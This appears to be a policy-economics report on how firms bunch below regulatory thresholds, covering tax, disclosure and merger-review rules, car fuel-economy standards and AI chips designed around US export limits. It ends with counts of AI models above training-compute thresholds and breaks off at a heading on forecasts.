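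The British records fit this account. Companies were more likely to register voluntarily if they spent more on inputs, sold less to consumers or faced weaker competition, which makes it easier to pass the tax on. A one-standard-deviation difference in any of these raised the probability by about four to five percentage points. Among companies that were unlikely to register voluntarily, bunching was greater for those that spent less on inputs, sold more to consumers or faced stronger competition. Inertia explains some of the voluntary registrations, but about half the companies that were registered and below the threshold in 2004–05 were still registered and below it three years later.

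The pile was less sharp than in several other studies of notches, partly because so many companies had no reason to avoid the threshold. Liu and colleagues also had to use turnover from corporation tax returns, which includes exports and exempt sales that the VAT threshold leaves out. This spreads the pile, so they treat their estimates as a lower bound. They found evidence, which they describe as only suggestive, that companies under-reported sales to stay below the threshold.

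In Britain, companies that sell to the public bunched more, while in Spain the average response was larger among firms that sell to other businesses.

| Spanish industry | Average reduction in reported revenue |
|---|---|
| Specialised construction | €203,000 |
| Transport | €161,000 |
| Wholesale trade | €138,000 |
| Restaurants and hotels | €95,000 |
| Retail trade | €81,000 |

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez attribute this to how easily auditors can trace sales. Spanish firms must list their transactions with suppliers and customers, so a skilled auditor can compare a wholesaler's sales with the purchases its customers report. Diners rarely keep receipts, so even a skilled auditor may miss a restaurant's hidden cash sales. The restaurant therefore loses little by coming under the unit's supervision, even if it evades more tax than the wholesaler.

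The evidence from the two countries suggests that no type of firm is especially prone to bunching. Firms respond when crossing a particular threshold is costly for them, so a study of one rule is little help in predicting which firms would respond to another.

Firms that can adjust more easily may also respond more. In Spain, the quarter of firms with the most buildings and equipment had an average response of €88,000, compared with €134,000 for the quarter with the least. This evidence is weak because Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no statistically significant relationship of this kind across industries.

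Fixed compliance costs should matter most where the threshold is low. Finland's VAT threshold was low, and paperwork explained most of the bunching there. Suzuki and Kawakubo (2021), in *Are SMEs Avoiding Compliance Costs?*, reached a similar conclusion for Japan, using changes in the VAT rate and threshold over three decades to separate the effect of the tax from that of compliance costs. Liu and colleagues expect compliance costs to matter less in Britain because its threshold is about ten times Finland's and its VAT system is fairly simple.

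### Closer scrutiny without a new tax

Spain's Large Taxpayers Unit imposes no new tax and requires no new forms, yet firms bunch below its threshold, probably because the firms it monitors end up paying more of the tax they already owe. Monitoring alone can therefore be enough to cause bunching. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez calculate that firms just above the threshold reported about €60,000 more taxable profit than they would have below it, which cost them about €19,500 in corporate tax. Adding payroll tax and VAT brings the extra tax to about €63,000.

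Two other Spanish thresholds help show how the response varies with the money at stake. Small firms below one qualify for a lower corporate tax rate, and firms above the other must have their accounts externally audited and file a longer tax return.

| Spanish threshold | Yearly cost of crossing | Bunching |
|---|---|---|
| Lower corporate tax rate for small firms (€1.5 million of revenue at first, €8 million by 2007) | At most about €4,500, or €6,000 from 2005 | None, except in 2004, when it coincided with the €6 million threshold |
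| External audit and longer tax return (€4.75 million of revenue, combined with other tests) | Audit fees of €10,000 to €30,000 | Modest |
| Large Taxpayers Unit (€6 million of revenue) | About €20,000 to €63,000 in extra tax | Substantial |

Firms ignored a tax cut of five percentage points but reacted strongly to monitoring, which Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez find remarkable. It seems less surprising given that firms lost at most about €6,000 a year by outgrowing the lower rate, which applied only to the first €90,121 of profit and later to the first €120,202. They may have reacted more to monitoring simply because it would have cost them more.

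The comparison is imperfect because the rules differ in other ways. The cutoff for the lower tax rate kept moving, so firms had less time to adjust to it. The audit requirement applied only to firms that exceeded two of three limits, on revenue, assets and employees, in two consecutive years. The €4.75 million revenue limit therefore mattered only to firms that exceeded exactly one of the other two. A threshold with several conditions will usually produce less bunching at any one of them, even if firms dislike the duty just as much.

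### Disclosure by multinational companies

Country-by-country reporting is probably the closest precedent for an AI law that requires disclosure above $500 million of revenue. Since 2016, multinational groups with at least €750 million in revenue have had to give European tax authorities a breakdown of their activities and taxes in each country, which the authorities do not publish. In *Regulatory avoidance responses to private Country-by-Country Reporting*, Hugger (2024) found that the number of companies just below the threshold rose after the rule took effect.

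In an earlier working paper, Hugger (2019) reported that the excess was larger among types of company that would find reporting more costly, including private companies, and among those that could adjust their revenue more easily. Neither paper's excess mass measures the cost of filing the report, because a company also has to consider what tax officials will do with it.

Hugger's working paper suggests that higher taxes are a large part of the cost of the reporting rule. Effective tax rates rose by about one percentage point among companies subject to the rule, compared with those that were not. A group with €60 million in profit would pay roughly €600,000 more a year with that increase, which could easily exceed the cost of compiling a report. Companies with aggressive tax arrangements therefore had the most to lose by disclosing them.

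The disclosure rule may also have changed where companies do business. *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure* finds that companies subject to the rule increased their spending on capital and labour in Europe, especially in countries with preferential tax regimes. This may be because a company looks less suspicious if it has real staff and offices where it reports its profits. Hugger, by contrast, found that total tax payments did not rise and suggested that companies in scope may have reduced their economic activity. Both could be true if companies shifted activity between countries, but it is hard to say whether disclosure made these companies larger or smaller overall.

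Later studies will have trouble separating this rule's effects from those of others, because the global minimum tax on multinationals uses the same €750 million threshold, as does a European directive that requires companies to publish country-level figures on revenue, profit, tax and employees. A company just below the threshold today may be avoiding a confidential report, a public one or a tax. *Comply, Refuse, or Defer* (Aliprandi, Cretu and Valuta, 2026) provides early evidence on how companies have responded to the directive.

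### Public companies and the audit of controls

Some disclosure and governance rules in American securities law have thresholds based on a company's *public float*, the market value of its shares held by outside investors. Under Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers must assess the controls meant to prevent errors in the company's accounts, and at larger companies an outside auditor must check the assessment. Between 2003 and 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission postponed compliance for companies with a float below $75 million.

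A company can reduce its float without changing its business. If outsiders own 90% of a $90 million company, its float is $81 million. If insiders buy enough shares to cut that stake to 80%, the float falls to $72 million. The company can also pay cash to shareholders, which lowers the value of each share, or announce bad news before the date on which the float is measured.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found signs of all of these among companies with an incentive to stay below $75 million. These companies also invested less, which is a real response, while share purchases by insiders mainly change who owns the company. Disclosing more bad news is harder to classify, because the news may be true and only its timing may have changed.

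In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2021) studied several float thresholds that regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012 and found significant bunching around them. They estimated the cost of the rules by assuming that companies weigh it against the cost of distorting their financial structure to stay small. According to Columbia Business School, the rules cost companies near some thresholds 1.2% to 1.8% of their market value. For a company worth $75 million, that would be about $0.9 million to $1.4 million.

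The estimate for the median American public company was 4.3% of market value. Ewens and colleagues nonetheless conclude that regulation explains little of the fall in the number of public companies, from over 8,000 in the 1990s to about 4,000. The median figure is less certain than the estimates for companies near the thresholds, because the economists had to extrapolate from those companies to others that may have been far from a threshold.

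All these figures depend on how much companies must spend to stay below the threshold. If they can cut their float by 10% for $50,000, the same amount of bunching implies a much cheaper audit than if the cut costs $1 million. Nobody observes this avoidance cost, so Ewens and colleagues inferred it with a model.

The evidence at $75 million gives some reason to doubt that the costs were high. Bunching there was undetectable from 1993 to 2002, before the audit rules, and appeared from 2003, so the Act probably caused it. But it was fairly small and had almost disappeared by 2010. The audits may have become cheaper with experience, or companies may have decided that avoiding them wasn't worth a depressed share price.

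Direct evidence on costs is also limited. In 2025, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared 96 companies and found that compliance costs were 19% higher at those without an exemption. The non-exempt companies were generally larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the exemption, and the sample was not representative of all companies. The office also found that audit costs generally rose when a company lost its exemption, and that compliance was a heavier burden, relative to size, for smaller companies.

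These records suggest that disclosure and audit duties can cause bunching without any tax. The response was clear where disclosure would expose tax avoidance, but smaller and apparently temporary where companies mainly faced the expense of an audit. The records therefore don't support a single estimate of how much bunching to expect.

### Mergers priced below the review threshold

Merger review involves no tax either, and the paperwork costs little compared with the value of a deal. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, American companies must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission before completing a merger above a certain size. A merger between competitors may be profitable because it lets them raise prices, and notification gives the agencies a chance to stop it.

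Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the values that trigger merger review. In a 2021 summary, Kepler and colleagues point out that the Federal Trade Commission updates its threshold every year. A preference for round prices is therefore unlikely to explain the excess, because it would not make the excess move with the threshold.

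Deals just below the threshold tended to include financial and governance terms that left more room to negotiate and assign a low value, which helps to explain how buyers stayed under it. For example, a buyer could pay less at first and promise the seller a further payment if the business does well. This is mostly a reporting response because the merger still goes ahead, but it can affect competition. After such deals, share values, profit margins and product prices rose at both the buyers and their competitors.

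Gains for both buyers and their competitors suggest that the mergers weakened competition, because competitors would probably have lost business if the mergers had only made the buyers more efficient. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* similarly reports that the shares of buyers and their competitors did better after mergers that avoided notification than after other mergers. However, companies choose which deals to keep below the threshold, so those deals may differ from the rest in other ways.

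A change in the law gives better evidence that review deters mergers altogether. According to *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, amendments that took effect in 2001 raised the minimum deal size from $15 million to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) found that antitrust investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero while mergers between competitors rose sharply, and he attributes practically all of the rise to the weaker scrutiny. Companies made deals they would otherwise have avoided, rather than just changing the price of deals they would have made anyway.

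Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that American dialysis mergers exempt from notification almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and reduced the quality of care. It estimates that requiring notification of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have cost about $10 million and produced benefits of about $2 billion. Since filing costs so little, companies that avoid notification are probably avoiding a possible investigation, and an estimate of the notch that counted only the filing cost would be far too low.

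American merger review also depends on the book value of the acquired assets, as well as the price of the deal. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, note that accounting rules keep most intangible capital, such as software a company has developed itself, off the balance sheet. They find that thousands of acquisitions of companies with a lot of intangible capital went unreported as a result. The buyers gained market value and charged higher markups, especially when the two companies' products overlapped. A bunching estimate would miss most of these deals, because a company whose main assets are not on its balance sheet can be well below the threshold without trying.

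## Product specifications: cars and AI chips built to fit a limit

Some rules apply to a product's design rather than the size of the firm that sells it. A carmaker decides what a car will weigh and how much fuel it will use before production begins, much as an AI developer plans the size of a training run before starting it. Engineers can measure these quantities accurately and change them in small amounts, so they face fewer of the frictions that kept Danish employees and Pakistani taxpayers from adjusting. A design change also applies to every copy sold, so one that saves $1,000 a car saves $50 million if the design sells 50,000 cars.

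### Fuel-economy ratings just past a step

American carmakers pay the Gas Guzzler Tax on every passenger car with a combined fuel-economy rating below 22.5 miles per gallon (mpg). The tax is $1,000 for a car rated from 21.5 to 22.4 mpg, $1,300 for one rated from 20.5 to 21.4, and rises in steps to $7,700 for cars below 12.5. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers precisely adjust ratings so that cars just qualify for better treatment.

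Because the tax changes in steps, it can reward a small improvement in fuel economy more than a larger one. Raising a car's rating from 22.4 to 22.5 mpg saves about 20 gallons of fuel over 100,000 miles and cuts the tax by $1,000, while raising it from 21.6 to 22.4 saves about 165 gallons but leaves the tax unchanged. A carmaker with a limited engineering budget therefore has good reason to improve the first car rather than the second.

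Sallee and Slemrod found the same behaviour at steps that involve no tax. Labels on new cars in the United States round fuel economy to a whole number, so a car that achieves 24.5 mpg is labelled 25 and one that achieves 24.4 is labelled 24. Carmakers apparently expect buyers to care about the difference. Canada introduced stepped rebates for efficient vehicles and a stepped levy on inefficient ones in 2007, and ratings there also clustered on the favourable side of the steps.

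These steps make the counterfactual unusually easy to estimate. Without them, we would not expect many more cars to have ratings ending in .5 than in .4. A researcher can therefore compare neighbouring tenths at many steps instead of fitting a curve across a wide window.

A carmaker can improve a car's rating by fitting tyres with lower resistance, a real response that saves fuel for every driver, or by carefully preparing the test car, which may improve only the rating. The ratings alone do not show which the carmaker did, so a better rating does not necessarily mean that a car uses less fuel on the road.

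### Adding weight in Japan

Japanese carmakers could get closer to meeting a fuel-economy standard by making their cars heavier, because the government has set lower targets for heavier cars, which are harder to make fuel-efficient. This is an example of *attribute-based regulation*, in which a rule's strictness depends on a feature the rule does not target, in this case weight.

Under the standards for 2010, the target fell in steps as weight rose. A car that weighed 1,510 kg had a target of 13 kilometres per litre (km/l), while one that weighed 1,520 kg had a target of 10.5 km/l, which is 19% lower. A car could miss its target as long as the firm's average fuel economy, weighted by sales, reached the average of its cars' targets. Firms could not trade credits with each other. Moving one popular model into a heavier class still made the whole firm's obligation easier to meet.

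The heavier side of each step is the favourable one, so bunching should appear at or just above the step. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used this pattern to show that vehicle weight rose in response to the rules. Ito and Sallee (2014), a working paper with the same title, describes the data and method in detail. The data cover every new vehicle configuration sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,200 to 1,700 a year, with weights recorded in units of 10 kg.

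Each step had more than twice as many cars as neighbouring weights. In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule with narrower weight classes, and the bunching moved to the new steps. This is strong evidence that the rule caused the bunching, because an engineering reason for building cars of exactly 1,520 kg would have remained after the schedule changed.

To measure the bunching, Ito and Sallee adapted the method Chetty and colleagues had used in Denmark, leaving out only the 10 kg bin at each step. They then raised the curve in the class below each step until it accounted for the cars that had moved up. The table shows results for some of the larger steps in the old schedule, excluding very small cars.

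| Weight at the step | Target below the step (km/l) | Target at the step (km/l) | Cars at the step, as a multiple of the number predicted | Average weight added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 kg | 17.9 | 16.0 | 2.4 | 104 kg |
| 1,270 kg | 16.0 | 13.0 | 2.5 | 147 kg |
| 1,520 kg | 13.0 | 10.5 | 3.8 | 115 kg |
| 1,770 kg | 10.5 | 8.9 | 3.5 | 129 kg |
| 2,020 kg | 8.9 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 121 kg |

The rules made about 10% of vehicles on the Japanese market heavier. On average, those vehicles weighed 110 kg (about 10%) more than they otherwise would have.

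The estimated share of vehicles that gained weight is more reliable than the estimate of how much they gained. Nearly all of the excess vehicles at each step were in a single 10 kg bin, so the excess is clear with almost any curve a researcher might fit. The estimated gain depends on what those cars would otherwise have weighed, and Ito and Sallee assume that they all came from the class immediately below. Most classes in the old schedule were 250 kg wide, so cars drawn evenly from one would have gained 125 kg on average, whatever the strength of the incentive. Their preferred method uses the shape of the observed distribution instead of assuming an even spread, but it gives similar answers. Under the newer schedule, with classes about half as wide, the estimated gains for ordinary cars fell to between 50 and 92 kg. Some models had probably crossed two steps, in which case the method understates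 their gains.

Extra weight protects a car's occupants but makes the car more dangerous to everyone else. Ito and Sallee used a US estimate that an extra 454 kg raises a car's chance of being involved in a death by 0.09 percentage points. Valuing a life at $9.3 million, they calculated a cost of about $2,000 for each car that had gained 110 kg. If 10% of the 5 million cars sold in Japan each year gained that much weight, the total cost would be about $1 billion a year.

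This total is rough. In a February 2014 draft, Ito and Sallee estimated it at about $700 million, with an average weight gain of around 100 kg. The change in added weight explains only part of the difference between the totals, so the rest must come from other figures in the calculation. The 10% is a share of vehicle configurations rather than sales, so the share of cars on the road would be different if the configurations that gained weight sold better or worse than others.

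### A rule with two conditions at once

In 2009 Japan also began subsidizing buyers of models that met the 2015 standard early. The subsidy was about $1,000, or $700 for *kei* cars, a class of very small cars with engines below 0.66 litres. Models that beat the standard by 10% or 20% qualified for larger benefits. Each model had to qualify separately, based on the combination of its fuel economy and weight.

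Suppose a car weighs 1,500 kg and travels 12.8 km per litre. Its target under the new schedule is 14.4 km/l, so it needs to gain 1.6 km/l. But the target falls to 13.2 km/l at 1,540 kg. If the carmaker adds 40 kg, the car needs to gain only 0.4 km/l, plus enough to offset the extra weight. Ito and Sallee call this a "double notched" policy, because compliance depends on both weight and fuel economy, and the fuel economy target falls in steps as weight rises.

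They matched 675 models sold in 2008, before the subsidy, with their counterparts in 2012. Models that started close to the staircase were more likely to qualify for the subsidy, and those that qualified usually ended up just above it. Apart from *kei* cars, most qualifying models became heavier and more fuel-efficient. Models that did not qualify generally changed much less, which suggests that the changes were not simply part of a market-wide trend.

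*Kei* cars offer a comparison because the target hardly changed over their range of weights, so extra weight did little to help them qualify. Most of the *kei* cars that gained the subsidy improved their fuel economy and became slightly lighter. Ito and Sallee acknowledge that *kei* car buyers may also care more about fuel economy than other buyers do, which could explain part of the difference.

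Counting cars at the weight steps would miss much of the response to such a rule, because a car model that qualified through better fuel economy alone would not show up there. Similarly, counting firms by compute alone or revenue alone could miss responses to the joint compute and revenue test in AI law.

Following individual models also let Ito and Sallee estimate what redesigns cost. Let W be the change in a model's weight in units of 100 kg, and C the change in its fuel consumption in litres per 100 km. They assumed that the cost to carmakers and buyers combined was

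αW² + βC² + γWC.

A carmaker should redesign a model for the subsidy if the cheapest qualifying design costs less than the subsidy is worth. Researchers can therefore estimate the overall cost of redesign from which models qualified, and the relative costs of changing weight and fuel economy from the mix carmakers chose. In the simplest version, changing a car's weight by 100 kg cost about $1,600 and changing its fuel consumption by one litre per 100 km cost about $1,500. Changing one had little effect on the cost of changing the other. Because costs rise with the square of the change, adding 50 kg would cost about $400 and adding 25 kg about $100, so a carmaker could cheaply move a model already near a step.

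The dollar figures are less reliable than the ratio between them. Carmakers were preparing for the new fleet-wide standard at the same time, and some would have redesigned their models without a subsidy. When Ito and Sallee allowed for this, both figures more than doubled but stayed about equal.

### What the added weight costs

If every car had to reach the same target, a large car might need an expensive new engine while a small one needed no change. Setting a lower target for heavier cars spreads the effort more evenly, but it also gives carmakers an incentive to add weight. Ito and Sallee used their cost estimates to compare three rules that would each reduce average fuel consumption by about 10%.

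| Rule | Cost per car, simplest version | Cost per car, allowing for fleet standards |
|---|---|---|
| Target depends on weight, and every car must meet it | $1,843 | $3,975 |
| One target for all cars, and every car must meet it | $3,590 | $7,272 |
| One target for all cars, with credit trading | $731 | $1,309 |

The weight-based rule costs about half as much as a single target that every car must meet, and added weight accounts for roughly 30% of the rule's cost. Credit trading does much better because firms that can improve their cars cheaply sell credits to firms that cannot. Firms then make improvements where they cost least, and none has a reason to add weight.

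The advantage of trading is smaller in the published version. There, the weight-based rule cost twice as much as a single target with credit trading, according to *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High 2018). In the working paper, it cost two and a half to three times as much. The three rules rank in the same order in both versions.

These simulations rely on strong assumptions. Ito and Sallee assume that every car model has the same cost function, that buyers' tastes did not change between 2008 and 2012, and that no model would leave the market. A single target that every car had to meet would probably force some large cars off the market, so its cost could differ substantially from the estimate in the table.

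Attribute-based rules also have a theoretical defence. Kellogg (2019), in *Output and Attribute-Based Carbon Regulation Under Uncertainty*, shows that they can always do better on average than flat emission standards when regulators are unsure how strong demand for the attribute will be, provided that each extra unit of emissions does about the same harm. If buyers unexpectedly want larger cars, a flat standard becomes much more expensive to meet, while a size-based one loosens automatically. This justifies some dependence on size, though not necessarily as much as regulators choose. Ito and Sallee point out that officials fitted the American and Japanese targets to the existing relationship between size and fuel economy, without allowing for carmakers' response.

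### America's smooth slope

The United States also gives larger vehicles lower fuel-economy targets, but without steps. In 2007 Congress required standards set by a mathematical function of vehicle attributes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) based the function on a vehicle's *footprint*, which is the distance between the axles multiplied by the distance between the left and right wheels. In 2012 the target was 36.2 mpg for the Honda Fit, which had a footprint of 40 square feet, and 29.4 mpg for the Chrysler 300, which had a footprint of 53 square feet.

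Ito and Sallee's theory shows how such a slope affects design. Write a for a car's size, e for its fuel economy and σ(a) + κ for its target, where κ sets the overall strictness of the rule. If each mile per gallon above the target is worth λ to the carmaker, the rule adds

λ(e − σ(a) − κ)

to the value of building the car. Another square foot therefore adds −λσ′(a), where σ′(a) is the slope of the target. This is a subsidy for size, because the slope is negative.

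Between the Fit and the Chrysler, the target fell by about half a mile per gallon for each extra square foot. If a mile per gallon is worth $100 to the carmaker (an invented figure), each extra square foot is worth about $52, whether the car has 43 square feet or 47. In Japan, by contrast, a carmaker gained nothing from adding weight until the car reached the next step, and then gained a lot at once.

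The American rule makes no particular footprint especially attractive, so vehicles do not bunch at any one size. If every carmaker enlarged every model by 3%, the distribution of footprints would shift to the right and stay as smooth as before. A curve fitted to it would show no excess mass, even though the rule had changed every vehicle. An absence of bunching therefore does not show that a rule leaves designs undistorted. Bunching methods detect responses that differ sharply from one size to the next, and a rule that varies smoothly with size produces similar responses at neighbouring sizes.

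In *Design incentives to increase vehicle size*, Whitefoot and Skerlos (2012) simulated a market in which competing carmakers could change their vehicles' dimensions, add fuel-saving technology and trade acceleration for fuel economy. They repeated the simulation under a wide range of assumptions about what buyers want. Average vehicle size rose by 2% to 32% in every case except one, in which buyers cared very little about size and a great deal about acceleration. The larger vehicles reduced fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg and raised carbon dioxide emissions by 5% to 15%.

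*CAFE standards create profit incentive for larger vehicles* (Moore, 2011) describes a simulation of 473 vehicles in which average footprint increased by between 1 and 16 square feet. Skerlos thought the true figure was probably somewhere in the middle. The wide range reflects uncertainty about buyers, so the study is better evidence that carmakers have an incentive to build larger vehicles than of how strongly they would respond to it.

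### Did American cars get bigger?

The average footprint of a new vehicle reached a record 49.9 square feet in the 2015 model year, according to Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data cited by Green Car Reports. That was about one square foot, or 2%, more than in 2008. The increase is at the bottom of Whitefoot and Skerlos's range, but their simulation compared vehicles with and without the incentive to enlarge them, whereas the EPA figures also reflect many other changes between 2008 and 2015.

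The EPA attributed the growth largely to sales of trucks and sport utility vehicles (SUVs), which rose because fuel was cheap. The main objection to blaming the footprint rule is that the average can rise because buyers switch to larger models, even if no carmaker enlarges any model. But the rules may also have contributed to the switch. Light trucks have separate, easier standards, and Whitefoot and Skerlos found that the incentive to add size was stronger for them than for cars. The Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago reports that light trucks and SUVs made up 52% of the market in 2018, against a projected 36%, and that vehicles grew when officials had expected them to shrink. Partly for these reasons, fuel savings were more than a third below projections.

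A single car model can illustrate the incentive but can't prove its effect. Gardner Business Media's *Carmakers are making vehicles larger to ease fuel economy targets* describes a redesigned Buick LaCrosse with wheels 1.2 inches further apart and a wheelbase 2.7 inches longer. Its fuel economy target fell from 37.7 to 36.3 mpg. Buick may have wanted the lower target or just more room for passengers.

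A better test compares models that manufacturers had a strong incentive to enlarge with models that they did not. *Do Footprint-based CAFE Standards Make Car Models Bigger?* (Jean, 2015) used the 2011 target curve, which was steep between about 40 and 50 square feet and much flatter outside that range. It compared changes in footprint since 2009 for models of 41 to 49 square feet with changes for models below 39 or above 51. If the rule encouraged growth, the first group should have grown more.

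The results gave some support to this, but only when Jean assumed that the effect was larger for models with a higher market share. Carmakers had little time to respond within the period studied, because NHTSA set the curve in March 2009, the data end with the 2012 model year, and most models are redesigned only every few years. The weak result could mean that carmakers didn't respond or that they responded later.

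There is also disagreement about whether growth in car size would be a fault. Regulators adopted footprint targets partly to stop carmakers from meeting the standards by selling smaller, lighter cars, which critics considered dangerous. If the targets kept cars from shrinking as they would have under a flat standard, they achieved one of their aims. Ito and Sallee reply that larger cars mainly protect their own occupants, who already have a reason to pay for that protection, and endanger other people. They cite work by the economist Mark Jacobsen, who concluded that the footprint standards have roughly no overall effect on safety.

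NHTSA has since accepted part of the criticism of its rules. In *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), signed on 25 September, the agency blamed earlier standards for "regulatory distortions" that led carmakers to design cars that didn't match what buyers wanted. Regulators expect the new rule to produce an average of 34.9 mpg by the 2031 model year, down from an earlier projection of 50.4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026). Lower targets should reduce λ in the formula above, and with it the incentive to enlarge cars, even if the slope stays the same, because a carmaker that can easily meet its target gains little from reducing it further.

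### AI chips designed around export limits

American export controls have led chipmakers to redesign AI hardware in much the same way. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, with a policy of normally refusing one. The rule covered chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The processing score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Link speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters for training because developers spread a large model over thousands of chips.

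The limits almost exactly matched the specifications of the A100, a chip from Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI hardware. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and has a link speed of 600 GB/s. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for China, with the same score but a link speed of 400 GB/s. In 2023 it released the H800, a version of the newer H100 with the link speed reduced from 900 to 400 GB/s.

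Because the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, Nvidia needed to reduce only one of the two quantities. It kept the processing power and reduced link speed by more than the rule required, so a researcher looking for chips clustered just below 600 GB/s would not have found these two.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped link speed as a criterion and added *performance density*, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a buyer could combine several small chips, each below the score limit, to match the power of a restricted one. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its score was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier, for which exporters had to notify the government before selling to China, began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with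 a density of 3.2.

Both the A800 and the H800 were over the new limits. Nvidia responded with the H20, the L20 and the L2. The table gives scores and densities calculated from published specifications.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed between Nvidia chips (GB/s) | Performance density | Limit that the design stays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | None |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Link speed of 600 GB/s (2022) |
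| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | None |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Link speed of 600 GB/s (2022) |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Score of 2,400 (2023) |
| L20 | 1,912 | No dedicated link | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 (2023) |
| L2 | 1,544 | No dedicated link | 5.2 | Score of 1,600 (2023) |

The H20's score is 1.3% below 2,400, the L20's density is about 2% below 3.2, and the L2's score is 3.5% below 1,600. Nvidia did something similar with a gaming graphics card. Gaming cards needed a licence only if they scored 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090 scores about 5,285, and the version for China, the RTX 4090 D, scores about 4,707.

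There are far too few chip models to estimate bunching, but the evidence that the rules changed their design is strong. Nvidia sold the unrestricted versions of the A800 and H800 elsewhere, so anyone can compare the specifications directly, without estimating a counterfactual.

A seller will accept a large cut in performance when crossing a limit means losing the sale. The H20 uses the same basic silicon as the H100, but its processing score is about 85% lower. A seller would not plausibly accept a cut that large just to avoid paperwork. Nvidia accepted it because it otherwise could have sold nothing to most Chinese customers, and because it could disable parts of an existing chip instead of designing a new one.

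The reduction also overstates how much usefulness the H20 lost. Once link speed was no longer part of the test, Nvidia restored it to 900 GB/s. The H20 also had more memory than the standard H100, 96 gigabytes instead of 80, and could read from it faster, at 4,000 GB/s instead of 3,350. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model, so the H20 was much closer to the H100 for that work than its processing score suggests.

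The export limits changed in response to the chip designs, whereas the French employment rules stayed in place for decades. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off in a way that still allowed China to do AI, she would control the new chip the next day. The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence for that chip and for any other that matched its memory or link speeds. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mainly for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it could no longer use.

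Standard bunching models treat the threshold as fixed, so a firm that stays below it keeps the benefit indefinitely, but a chip designed to fit an export limit earns money only until officials revise the limit. A company that expects a quick revision should design the chip further below the limit or not develop it at all. Either choice would reduce bunching, even though the rule would matter just as much to the company.

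Some revisions have loosened the rules. In the summer of 2025 the government agreed to license the H20 again, and in August Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 then allowed case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. The H200, with a score of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800 GB/s, met both conditions without redesign. Nvidia's newer B200, with a score of about 36,000 and a memory speed of 8,000 GB/s, met neither. Chips below these limits still need a licence, so the limits affect only a seller's chance of getting one.

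## The record of AI training runs and revenues so far

Anyone can check how close Nvidia's chips come to an export limit, because Nvidia publishes their specifications. AI developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders mostly have to estimate it. In December 2026, however, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

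### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses the research organisation's dataset of notable models, which are highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, state of the art or historically important. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite Epoch AI's estimates that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26.

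Those counts are now far out of date. The compute used for frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 would have passed 10^26 about a year later.

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, outsiders can estimate its training compute fairly well. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations (FLOP), just over the European threshold. Outsiders can also estimate compute from the hardware. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, they perform about 3 × 10^25 operations.

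Many developers publish none of these figures, so outsiders have to guess them, and the errors multiply. Someone who overestimates a model's size by half and its training text by a factor of two will overestimate its compute threefold. An error of that size could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

Other models have no compute estimate. Epoch AI recorded 70 notable new models in 2023 but had compute figures for only 44. Smaller models are often missing from the dataset. In May 2025 at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. These omissions matter less near the frontier, where developers usually announce their largest models, but the dataset will probably miss more models above 10^25 FLOP as that threshold falls further behind the frontier.

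Epoch AI counts training runs rather than products. For example, it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese developer DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that treated each variant as a separate model would get a higher count.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

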